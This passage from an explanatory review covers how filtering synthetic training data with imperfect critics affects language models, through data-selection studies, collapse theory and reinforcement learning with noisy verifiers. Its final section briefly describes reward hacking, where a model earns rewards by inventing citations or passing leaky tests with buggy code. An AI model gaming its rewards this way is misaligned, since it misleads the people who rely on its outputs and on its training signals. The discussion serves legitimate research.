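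Models trained on examples that none of the strategies had selected did worse in most tests than models trained on random samples. The strategies therefore seem to identify useful examples, but a random sample may contain enough of them. Random selection is also nearly free. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that scoring Alpaca with GPT-3.5 costs $12.66, while training on the whole dataset costs $15.60.

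Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six methods of selecting 10,000 examples from each of two collections, one with a million examples and the other with over 440,000 conversations. They used two models and compared each result with five random subsets. None of the methods did significantly better than random selection. The significance test appears to pool scores from very different tasks, so it could easily miss a gain of a point or two, but the average scores support much the same conclusion. Of 24 results, five beat the best random run, when chance alone would produce about four, and ten fell below the worst random run.

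Xia and colleagues left out external critics such as GPT-4 because scoring so much data would cost too much. The closest method to an external critic that they tested was SelectIT, in which the model rates each example from 1 to 5 and then trains on the ones it rated highest. SelectIT scored 0.1 to 2.2 points below the random average in all four combinations of model and dataset. This is evidence against using a small untuned model as its own critic, but not against using a stronger model as the critic.

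In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected from up to 5.8 million examples. Their best method, RDS+, keeps the examples whose internal representations in the model are most similar to those of sample tasks. The table shows results for 326,000 selected examples. "Balanced random" draws evenly from the collection's sources, and IFD favours examples whose answers remain hard to predict even with the instruction.

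| Selection | Average of seven tests | AlpacaEval (general requests) | SQuAD (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 45.6 | 89.0 |
| Mixture chosen by people | 49.5 | 54.4 | 86.9 |
| Balanced random | 47.5 | 43.2 | 87.9 |
| IFD | 35.7 | 57.4 | 17.0 |

The model trained on data selected by RDS+ also matched one trained on the entire collection, which scored 50.8. So selection can outperform random sampling at this scale. But RDS+ measures relevance, and a false answer to a relevant question can rank highly. None of the methods used a critic to check for contradictions or hallucinations.

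### Autodata and the choice of difficulty

Meta's *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) produced larger gains by adjusting how hard the examples were. It had a model write questions about computer science papers and tested each one on a weak solver with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion. It accepted a question only if the strong solver averaged at least 65%, the weak solver stayed below 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points. After each failure, the model wrote a new question using feedback on what had gone wrong. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average.

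The researchers trained one version of the weak solver on 1,300 of these questions and another on 1,300 that the same model had written in one attempt with the *CoT-Self-Instruct* method. They tested both versions on held-out questions of each kind.

| Training questions | Score on one-attempt questions | Score on Autodata questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 36.6% |
| Written in one attempt | 72.7% | 50.0% |
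| Autodata | 77.4% | 63.2% |

Both training sets had passed the same quality check, which rejected questions that gave away the answer, lacked context or had malformed grading criteria, so the check can't explain the difference. Of the failed rounds, 80% produced questions that were too easy, and another 13% produced questions that the strong solver couldn't reliably answer. Some of those harder questions may have been faulty, so the loop probably removed a few flaws as well.

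In law, the loop made questions easier. The weak solver averaged only 16% on the one-attempt questions and often scored zero on every try, which gave reinforcement learning little signal. It averaged 28% on the accepted questions. Training on the accepted questions gave a score of 44.1% on a separate legal benchmark, compared with 37.7% for training on an equal number of one-attempt questions. The accepted questions were also much shorter, so difficulty may not account for the whole gain.

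The advantage was small on mathematical and scientific problems, at 71.9% against 71.1%. Training on both sets together, which doubled the amount of data, gave 71.4%. On the harder test problems, about half of the newly correct answers came from the model finishing within its length limit, so a better score after training doesn't necessarily mean that the data contained fewer errors.

### Why the results differ

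Some of these studies tried to remove bad examples, while others tried to choose the best 1% or 5%. When a developer keeps 10,000 examples out of a million, most of the discarded ones are presumably sound, and the result depends largely on which kinds of sound examples are kept. The large comparisons are therefore weak evidence about the effect of a filter that removes only contradictions and hallucinations.

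The initial flaw rate also affects how much a filter can improve the data. A critic that catches 80% of flawed examples and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones would cut the 46% flaw rate in the *Self-Instruct* audit to about 16%. It would cut a 5% flaw rate to about 1%, which changes few of the examples the model sees. This fits the larger benefit Yu and colleagues found for human requests and the very small training effects Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with their better generators.

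Scoring examples one at a time can also reduce variety. Xia and colleagues grouped similar examples and took the highest-scoring ones from each group, which improved most of the methods that score quality, one of them by 4.9 points with Llama 3. SelectIT's results barely changed, so lost variety doesn't explain why its ratings didn't help. Choosing long examples from each group gave Llama 3 better results than any of the six methods. A critic that favours long answers could produce a similar gain without detecting any errors.

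Which selection method looks better can depend on the test. IFD scored far above random selection on AlpacaEval and far below it on SQuAD. In Diddee and Ippolito's experiments, random subsets did worst on MMLU but were competitive on a wider set of tasks. The full dataset beat every subset on a test of judging answers. None of these tests directly measures whether the trained model repeats the kinds of error the filter removed.

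Studies also differ in several of these respects at once. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) finds that work on choosing data for particular tasks uses different candidate pools, budgets, similarity measures and selection algorithms, so even closely related methods can't be compared systematically.

### A filter without a control

The training experiment with the German law dataset succeeded, but the filter's effect is unknown because the filtered and unfiltered data also came from different prompts. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* describes two ways of generating questions from statutes. The simple method used one general prompt and no reviewer. The other used prompts for four levels of difficulty, from questions about a single clause to cases involving several sections, and a reviewer, which discarded 7,872 of 31,777 pairs.

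The table shows the share of open-ended questions about the German Civil Code that each model answered correctly, as judged by GPT-4.1. The questions came from sections that were not in the training data.

| Model | No legal training | Simple prompt, no reviewer | Four levels, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 37.6% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.8% | 46.6% | 76.4% |

The improvement is large, but the better data differed from the simple data in its prompts as well as its filtering. According to the paper, adding a reviewer to the simple method would have made the baseline less clear. Leaving the reviewer out is reasonable for testing the whole pipeline, but the prompts could then account for all of the gain, or the reviewer for a substantial part. Separating the two effects would require training two more models, one on all 31,777 graded pairs and one on a random 23,905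 of them.

The rejections suggest that the reviewer removed more repetition than errors. It rejected mostly pairs from the two easiest levels, where near-duplicates were common, and kept all 441 of the hardest. If 5% of those 441 had been flawed and the reviewer had caught half of the flawed ones, it would have rejected about 11. Either the generator made very few mistakes on the hardest questions, or the reviewer missed nearly all of those mistakes.

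### True statements that the model doesn't know

Even a perfect check against the statutes might leave in examples that encourage hallucination. Many of the German questions describe a client's problem without naming a law, and the answer has to cite the right section. The reviewer can confirm the citation from the statute, but a trained model that never learned the statute may learn to produce a plausible section number.

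*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a filter called NOVA. It draws on earlier studies that found fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes models overconfident. Suppose a training example asks when the Harrow Street baths opened and gives the correct answer, 1908, without including the passage. If the model's earlier training didn't cover the baths, it can't connect the date to anything it has learned. It may learn to answer such questions with an exact year, and later invent a year for another building.

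NOVA estimates what the model knows by having it answer each instruction several times before training. First it measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The program takes the model's internal representation of each answer as a list of numbers, and calculates:

spread = ½ log det(Σ) + constant

Σ is the covariance matrix of those representations, which describes how they vary together, and det is the determinant. Similar answers give a low spread, which suggests that the model knows the subject.

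The program then checks whether the model's answers agree with the stored answer. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, groups answers that imply each other. If six of ten sampled answers are 1908, two are 1912 and two are 1898, a stored answer of 1908 gets a match score of 0.6. A stored answer that agrees with none of them gets a score near 0. The program divides the match score by the spread to get the example's familiarity.

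In early tests, selecting by familiarity alone reduced hallucination but made the models worse at following instructions. Si and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on 3,751 examples with expert preferences to score quality, then ranked the data by quality and by familiarity and averaged the two ranks. The table compares models trained on all of Alpaca with models trained on 5% of it, chosen by NOVA or by one of three methods that don't measure familiarity. The biography score is the share of a model's statements about people that a reference source supports. LongFact also tests long factual answers, and FollowRAG tests whether answers stay faithful to supplied documents.

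| Training data | Biographies | LongFact | FollowRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 42.4 | 83.1 | 39.9 |
| 5% chosen by IFD | 48.1 | 83.9 | 41.4 |
| 5% chosen by CaR | 47.9 | 82.9 | 42.0 |
| 5% chosen by Nuggets | 48.2 | 84.9 | 41.5 |
| 5% chosen by NOVA | 50.3 | 87.6 | 44.8 |

NOVA did best on all three tests. On biographies, the other methods achieved about 70% of NOVA's gain over training on the full dataset, so much of the improvement may come from training on fewer examples. The comparison doesn't include training on a random 5% of the data, which would help settle this. NOVA's lead over the other methods can't all be credited to familiarity, because its quality ranking also influenced which examples it selected.

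A critic that checks only truth would keep the example about the baths, because 1908 is correct. A familiarity filter makes the opposite mistake when the model has learned something false. If nearly all of the model's sampled answers say 1918, a stored answer of 1918 looks familiar and the correct date looks unfamiliar. Neither check can therefore replace the other. Familiarity also has to be measured separately for each model, while a verdict on truth applies to any model that trains on the example.

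Filtering by familiarity also conflicts with teaching a model new facts, since it removes the examples that contain them. A developer who only wants the model to answer from documents can avoid much of this conflict by including the source passage in the instruction. The model then learns to take the answer from the passage, and the critic can check the answer against it.

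## Mathematical accounts of filtering with an imperfect critic

A training comparison measures what one filter did to one dataset. With a mathematical model, researchers can vary the critic's error rates and calculate the effect on the trained model, but they have to replace language with something much simpler, such as points in two classes or a linear relationship.

Much of this theory responds to model collapse, in which output gets worse and less varied over many rounds of training on generated data. A generator learns from a limited sample, so it makes errors and produces too few rare cases. A model trained on its output inherits those faults and adds its own. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degenerated without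 a filter but became sharper when a critic selected the images for each round.

Developers can also limit collapse by mixing in real data, or by adding each round's data to the old data instead of replacing it, according to earlier studies summarised in *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024). Developers who rely on filtering instead need to know how good the critic has to be.

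### The breakdown point

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, answered this for a simple classifier. Each example belongs to one of two classes, and the generator gives a share p of the examples the wrong label. The critic keeps a share φ of the correct examples and a share ψ of the wrong ones, so φ is one minus its false rejection rate and ψ is one minus its catch rate. With unlimited data, they proved that the trained classifier becomes as accurate as possible if p is below

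p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets every case wrong if p is above it.

The formula comes from comparing the wrong and correct examples that survive the filter. Surviving wrong examples make up pψ of the original data, and surviving correct ones make up (1 − p)φ. The two are equal when p = φ/(φ + ψ), which is p* in another form. With unlimited data, the majority of surviving examples determines what the classifier learns, and that majority is correct when p is below p* and wrong when p is above it. If the majority is wrong and there are only two classes, the classifier learns the exact reverse of the truth. The condition p < p* is therefore equivalent to a residual flaw rate below 50%.

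| Critic | φ | ψ | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Catches 35% of wrong examples | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Catches 80% of wrong examples | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 examples are wrong. The weaker critic keeps 3,900 wrong examples and 3,600 correct ones, so training fails. The better critic also keeps 3,600 correct examples but only 1,200 wrong ones, so training succeeds. If only 2,000 examples were wrong, training would succeed without a filter, so the theorem alone would not justify filtering.

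El Firdoussi and colleagues derived the same breakdown point, p*, but found that when data is limited, accuracy declines gradually as the error rate approaches it. A filter can therefore help even when the error rate is well below p*, because fewer examples are needed to outweigh the remaining errors.

They also tested this on the language model Falcon 2 11B, using 5,000 human preference examples and up to 35,000 synthetic ones. They swapped the better and worse answers in 10% or 50% of the synthetic examples and simulated two critics. One critic kept 90% of the correct examples and 20% of the swapped ones, and with it the model became safer as they added data. The other kept half of each, which is no better than random. With that critic, adding synthetic data could lower performance, and any benefit appeared only with very large amounts.

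### Errors that an average conceals

The theorem assumes two equally common classes, unlimited data, and a critic that decides on each example independently, with the same error rates in both classes. Language tasks don't fit these assumptions well. An open-ended question has many wrong answers, and they don't all push the model in the same direction, so a majority of wrong answers may be less harmful than in the theorem. But a critic that misses one false premise will probably miss similar ones, so the errors left after filtering can be concentrated in one kind of instruction.

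The proof by Feng and colleagues includes a case in which examples from different classes have nothing in common, so learning one class doesn't help with the other. Correct examples then have to outnumber wrong ones within each class, not just overall. The same reasoning suggests checking each kind of instruction separately, as in this invented dataset:

| Kind of instruction | Wrong before filtering | Correct before filtering | Catch rate | Wrong kept | Correct kept | Residual flaw rate |
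|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the cause of an event | 700 | 300 | 20% | 560 | 270 | 67% |
| All others | 300 | 8,700 | 80% | 60 | 7,830 | 0.8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 38% | 620 | 8,100 | 7% |

The critic keeps 90% of correct examples of both kinds, and the overall flaw rate looks low. But two thirds of the examples that ask for a cause are wrong, so the model may learn to make up causes.

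A critic can also reject correct answers more often when the problems are hard. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of critics in reinforcement learning, cites one that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues tested their theory on a task with known answers, predicting the eigenvalues of small matrices. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples and had it produce 50 candidate answers for each new matrix. At a tolerance of 1%, at least one candidate was right for 60.4% of the matrices, but the one the model rated most probable was right for only 19.2%, so the model often failed to pick out a correct answer it had produced.

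Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the generator's single answers, using critics that kept every correct answer and a chosen share of the wrong ones. Without a filter, even 10 million examples, 50 times the original number, produced a model worse than the generator. With a perfect critic, accuracy nearly doubled. The break-even point was a p* of about 0.65, where the critic keeps 54% of the wrong answers. This only loosely matches the theory, which predicts a value close to the generator's error rate. Feng and colleagues describe the two as close, but the generator got only 20.2% of its single answers right, an error rate of about 80%.

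They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 news articles and had it summarise all of them. They then selected summaries by word overlap with the human-written summary, by how predictable Llama 2 found the text, or by how predictable a fine-tuned Llama 3 found it. Selecting by overlap worked best. Selecting with Llama 2 produced a model better than the generator, while selecting with Llama 3 did about as well as random selection, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries.

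Feng and colleagues explain that p* depends on the critic's ability and on how its judgments relate to the generator's errors. The p* values they calculated put the three methods in the same order as the results did. They also suggest that Llama 2 selected examples that were easy to learn. But predictability is a crude criterion, and neither model was prompted to look for errors. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against using a stronger model as a critic that reads and judges each example.

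Calculating p* takes a labelled sample but no training run, so a developer can use it to compare candidate critics cheaply.

### When a perfect critic adds little

Rejecting wrong answers doesn't give a model any answers it couldn't already produce. In another eigenvalue experiment, Feng and colleagues compared training the generator further with training a new model, using a million examples for each. The generator's accuracy was about 66% at a tolerance of 2%.

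| Training examples | Generator, trained further | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Its single answers, unfiltered | 61.6% | 60.5% |
| Its answers with wrong ones rejected | 61.8% | 72.1% |
| The best of 50 candidates | 74.1% | 84.0% |

Rejection helped the new model a great deal but barely helped the generator, probably because the generator already solved the surviving examples. Choosing the best of 50 candidates improved both models because it supplied correct answers the generator would not normally give.

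Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analysed a similar effect in linear regression. Their critic measures each answer's error exactly and accepts it if the error is below a threshold δ. The share it accepts is roughly proportional to

min(1, δ / √(s² + d/n))

where s is the amount of randomness added to the generator's answers, d is the number of coefficients to estimate, and n is the number of real examples the generator learned from. Once the threshold is tight, halving it roughly halves the amount of training data. If the generator's own error is large compared with the added randomness, the accepted examples are mostly those it already fits well, and training on them corrects little.

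A tighter threshold can therefore make the trained model worse, even though every accepted answer is more accurate. When training updated only some of the model's coefficients, Sheen and Zhou found that the error first fell and then rose as they tightened the threshold. A moderate amount of randomness in the answers worked better than very little, because some of the resulting answers corrected the generator's errors. This suggests sampling varied answers before filtering, but it is unknown how far the result carries over to language models.

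Which correct examples to keep also depends on the generator. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) extended the classification theory to critics that select by difficulty as well as correctness. With abundant data and an excellent critic, it is best to keep hard examples if the generator is excellent and easy ones if it is poor. In the paper's simulations, using just the hard examples beat using all the data only when the generator was strong and data was plentiful.

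### Repeated retraining with a biased critic

The theorem by Feng and colleagues covers a single round of training. Yi and colleagues analysed what happens when a model generates data, a critic filters it, and the model trains on the result again and again. Their model is a linear regression, and the critic accepts an example (x, y) if

|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + c

Here θc is the critic's estimate of the coefficients, r is its tolerance, and c allows for random noise. The critic's bias is the distance between θc and the true coefficients. Unlike the critic in Sheen and Zhou's analysis, this one may use incorrect coefficients.

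One round of filtering reduces the random error in the estimate left over from the small original dataset, because the accepted examples cluster around the critic's belief. It also pulls the estimate towards that belief, which adds error if the belief is wrong. The round improves the model if the reduction in random error is larger than the added error and there are enough synthetic examples to keep new sampling noise small.

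Over many rounds, the random error fades and the pull continues. Yi and colleagues proved that, with growing amounts of accepted data, the model converges to θc, whatever the truth is. A simplified example shows how an early gain can reverse. Suppose the true value is 10, the first estimate is right on average but has a squared error of 4, and each round halves the distance to the critic's belief. Ignoring sampling noise, the expected squared error is:

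| Critic's belief | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no bias) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 11 (small bias) | 4 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 13 (large bias) | 4 | 3.25 | 5.31 | 6.95 | 9 |

If the critic's bias is small, the model is best after two rounds and then gets slightly worse, though it stays better than at the start. If the bias is large, the first round helps but the later ones do lasting damage. Because both critics improve the model in the first round, a developer who tests it only then would approve both.

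Making the critic stricter doesn't solve this, because in the analysis a smaller tolerance changes only how fast the model reaches the critic's belief. Changing where the model ends up requires a more accurate critic or information from another source.

The digit experiment fits this account. With a critic trained on 60,000 real images, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off. The best model scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 images. With critics trained on fewer images, the generator levelled off earlier or got worse. Yi and colleagues also retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, and it improved before levelling off. But that filter compared each summary with a human-written one, so the experiment doesn't test a biased critic on text.

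Linear regression assumes a single true answer, which open-ended writing lacks. Repeated selection can also reduce variety without introducing any false statements. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes how selecting for a single objective can reduce variety, and proposes alternating between conflicting objectives.

### Errors that survive every round

More optimistic results depend on a critic that makes no mistakes. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) analyses a procedure that keeps a model's good answers and sends the questions it gets wrong to an outside source, such as human annotators. The model eventually answers almost everything correctly, even if most of the outside answers are wrong. For example, if 10% of them are right, 58 rounds are enough to guarantee 95% accuracy with high probability, under suitable settings. But the critic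 must recognise every wrong answer, because if it accepts one, the question never goes to the outside source.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, analysed a loop with an imperfect critic. A stronger model corrects the answers that the critic rejects, and the original model trains on the corrections. Wrong answers that the critic accepts never produce a correction, so the error rate settles near

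initial error rate × share of wrong answers the critic accepts

If 20% of the answers are wrong and the critic accepts a fifth of those, about 4% of all answers stay wrong. Training on the corrections may fix some of these indirectly, but there is no way to tell from the critic's verdicts how many remain.

Rajput and colleagues could not test this limit on real models, because training on the corrections made the models worse in every setup they tried. They did demonstrate the measurement problem in one run on school mathematics, where the error rate estimated from the critic's verdicts stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The formulas above also treat the share of wrong answers that the critic accepts as fixed, but they found that GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion.

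An error can survive filtering when the model and its checker share it. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to read "at most 7" as "less than 7". The model then wrote tasks and programs to solve them, and trained on only the answers it gave that matched the programs' output. The programs ran correctly but contained the same misreading. After three rounds, the model answered correctly on at most 3% of test samples where the misreading mattered, compared with 23–58% across four runs when a copy without the misconception wrote the programs.

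The correct answers also had to pass the filter, which kept only tasks that the model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. Chauhan and colleagues planted another misconception so firmly that the model almost never gave the right answer, and the filter therefore discarded nearly all the tasks that could have corrected the misconception.

Correcting how a model handled "at most" introduced a new error. When the limit was not in the list, the corrected model sometimes also counted the nearest number above it. For example, asked how many numbers in the list 3, 9, 12 are at most 7, it might answer two instead of one. It counted too many in 18–38% of such cases. A test using only lists that include the limit would not have revealed this error.

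### Random and systematic errors in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the critic's verdicts serve as rewards while the model keeps producing new answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models how the share of wrong answers, p, changes over time:

rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, σ is the spread of the rewards, and J is the share of correct answers the critic accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. Everything except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero.

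This condition is easier to meet than the breakdown point. The critic that keeps 90% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones has a J of 0.25. Under Feng and colleagues' theorem, training with it fails if 60% of the examples are wrong. In reinforcement learning with the same critic, the model would still improve, because correct answers earn rewards more often than wrong ones and so become more common with each update.

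*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the rewards for programming tasks and found that they did little harm. The best average test score was 0.892 when the critic misjudged 5% of both correct and wrong programs, and 0.869 when it misjudged 30%. At 50%, where the verdicts carried no information, the score was still 0.781, which probably reflects what the model could do before training. The results come from a single random seed, so small differences mean little.

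According to *Checking the Checkers*, random errors mostly slow learning, while systematic errors that the model can learn to trigger make learning plateau or collapse. For example, if a critic accepts every answer that cites a plausible source, the model can earn rewards by inventing citations, and J for those answers is no longer positive.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training models from three families with program tests that sometimes accepted wrong code. As the theory predicts for a positive J, the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow in any family, though it clearly fell in only one. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that developers could have identified in advance.
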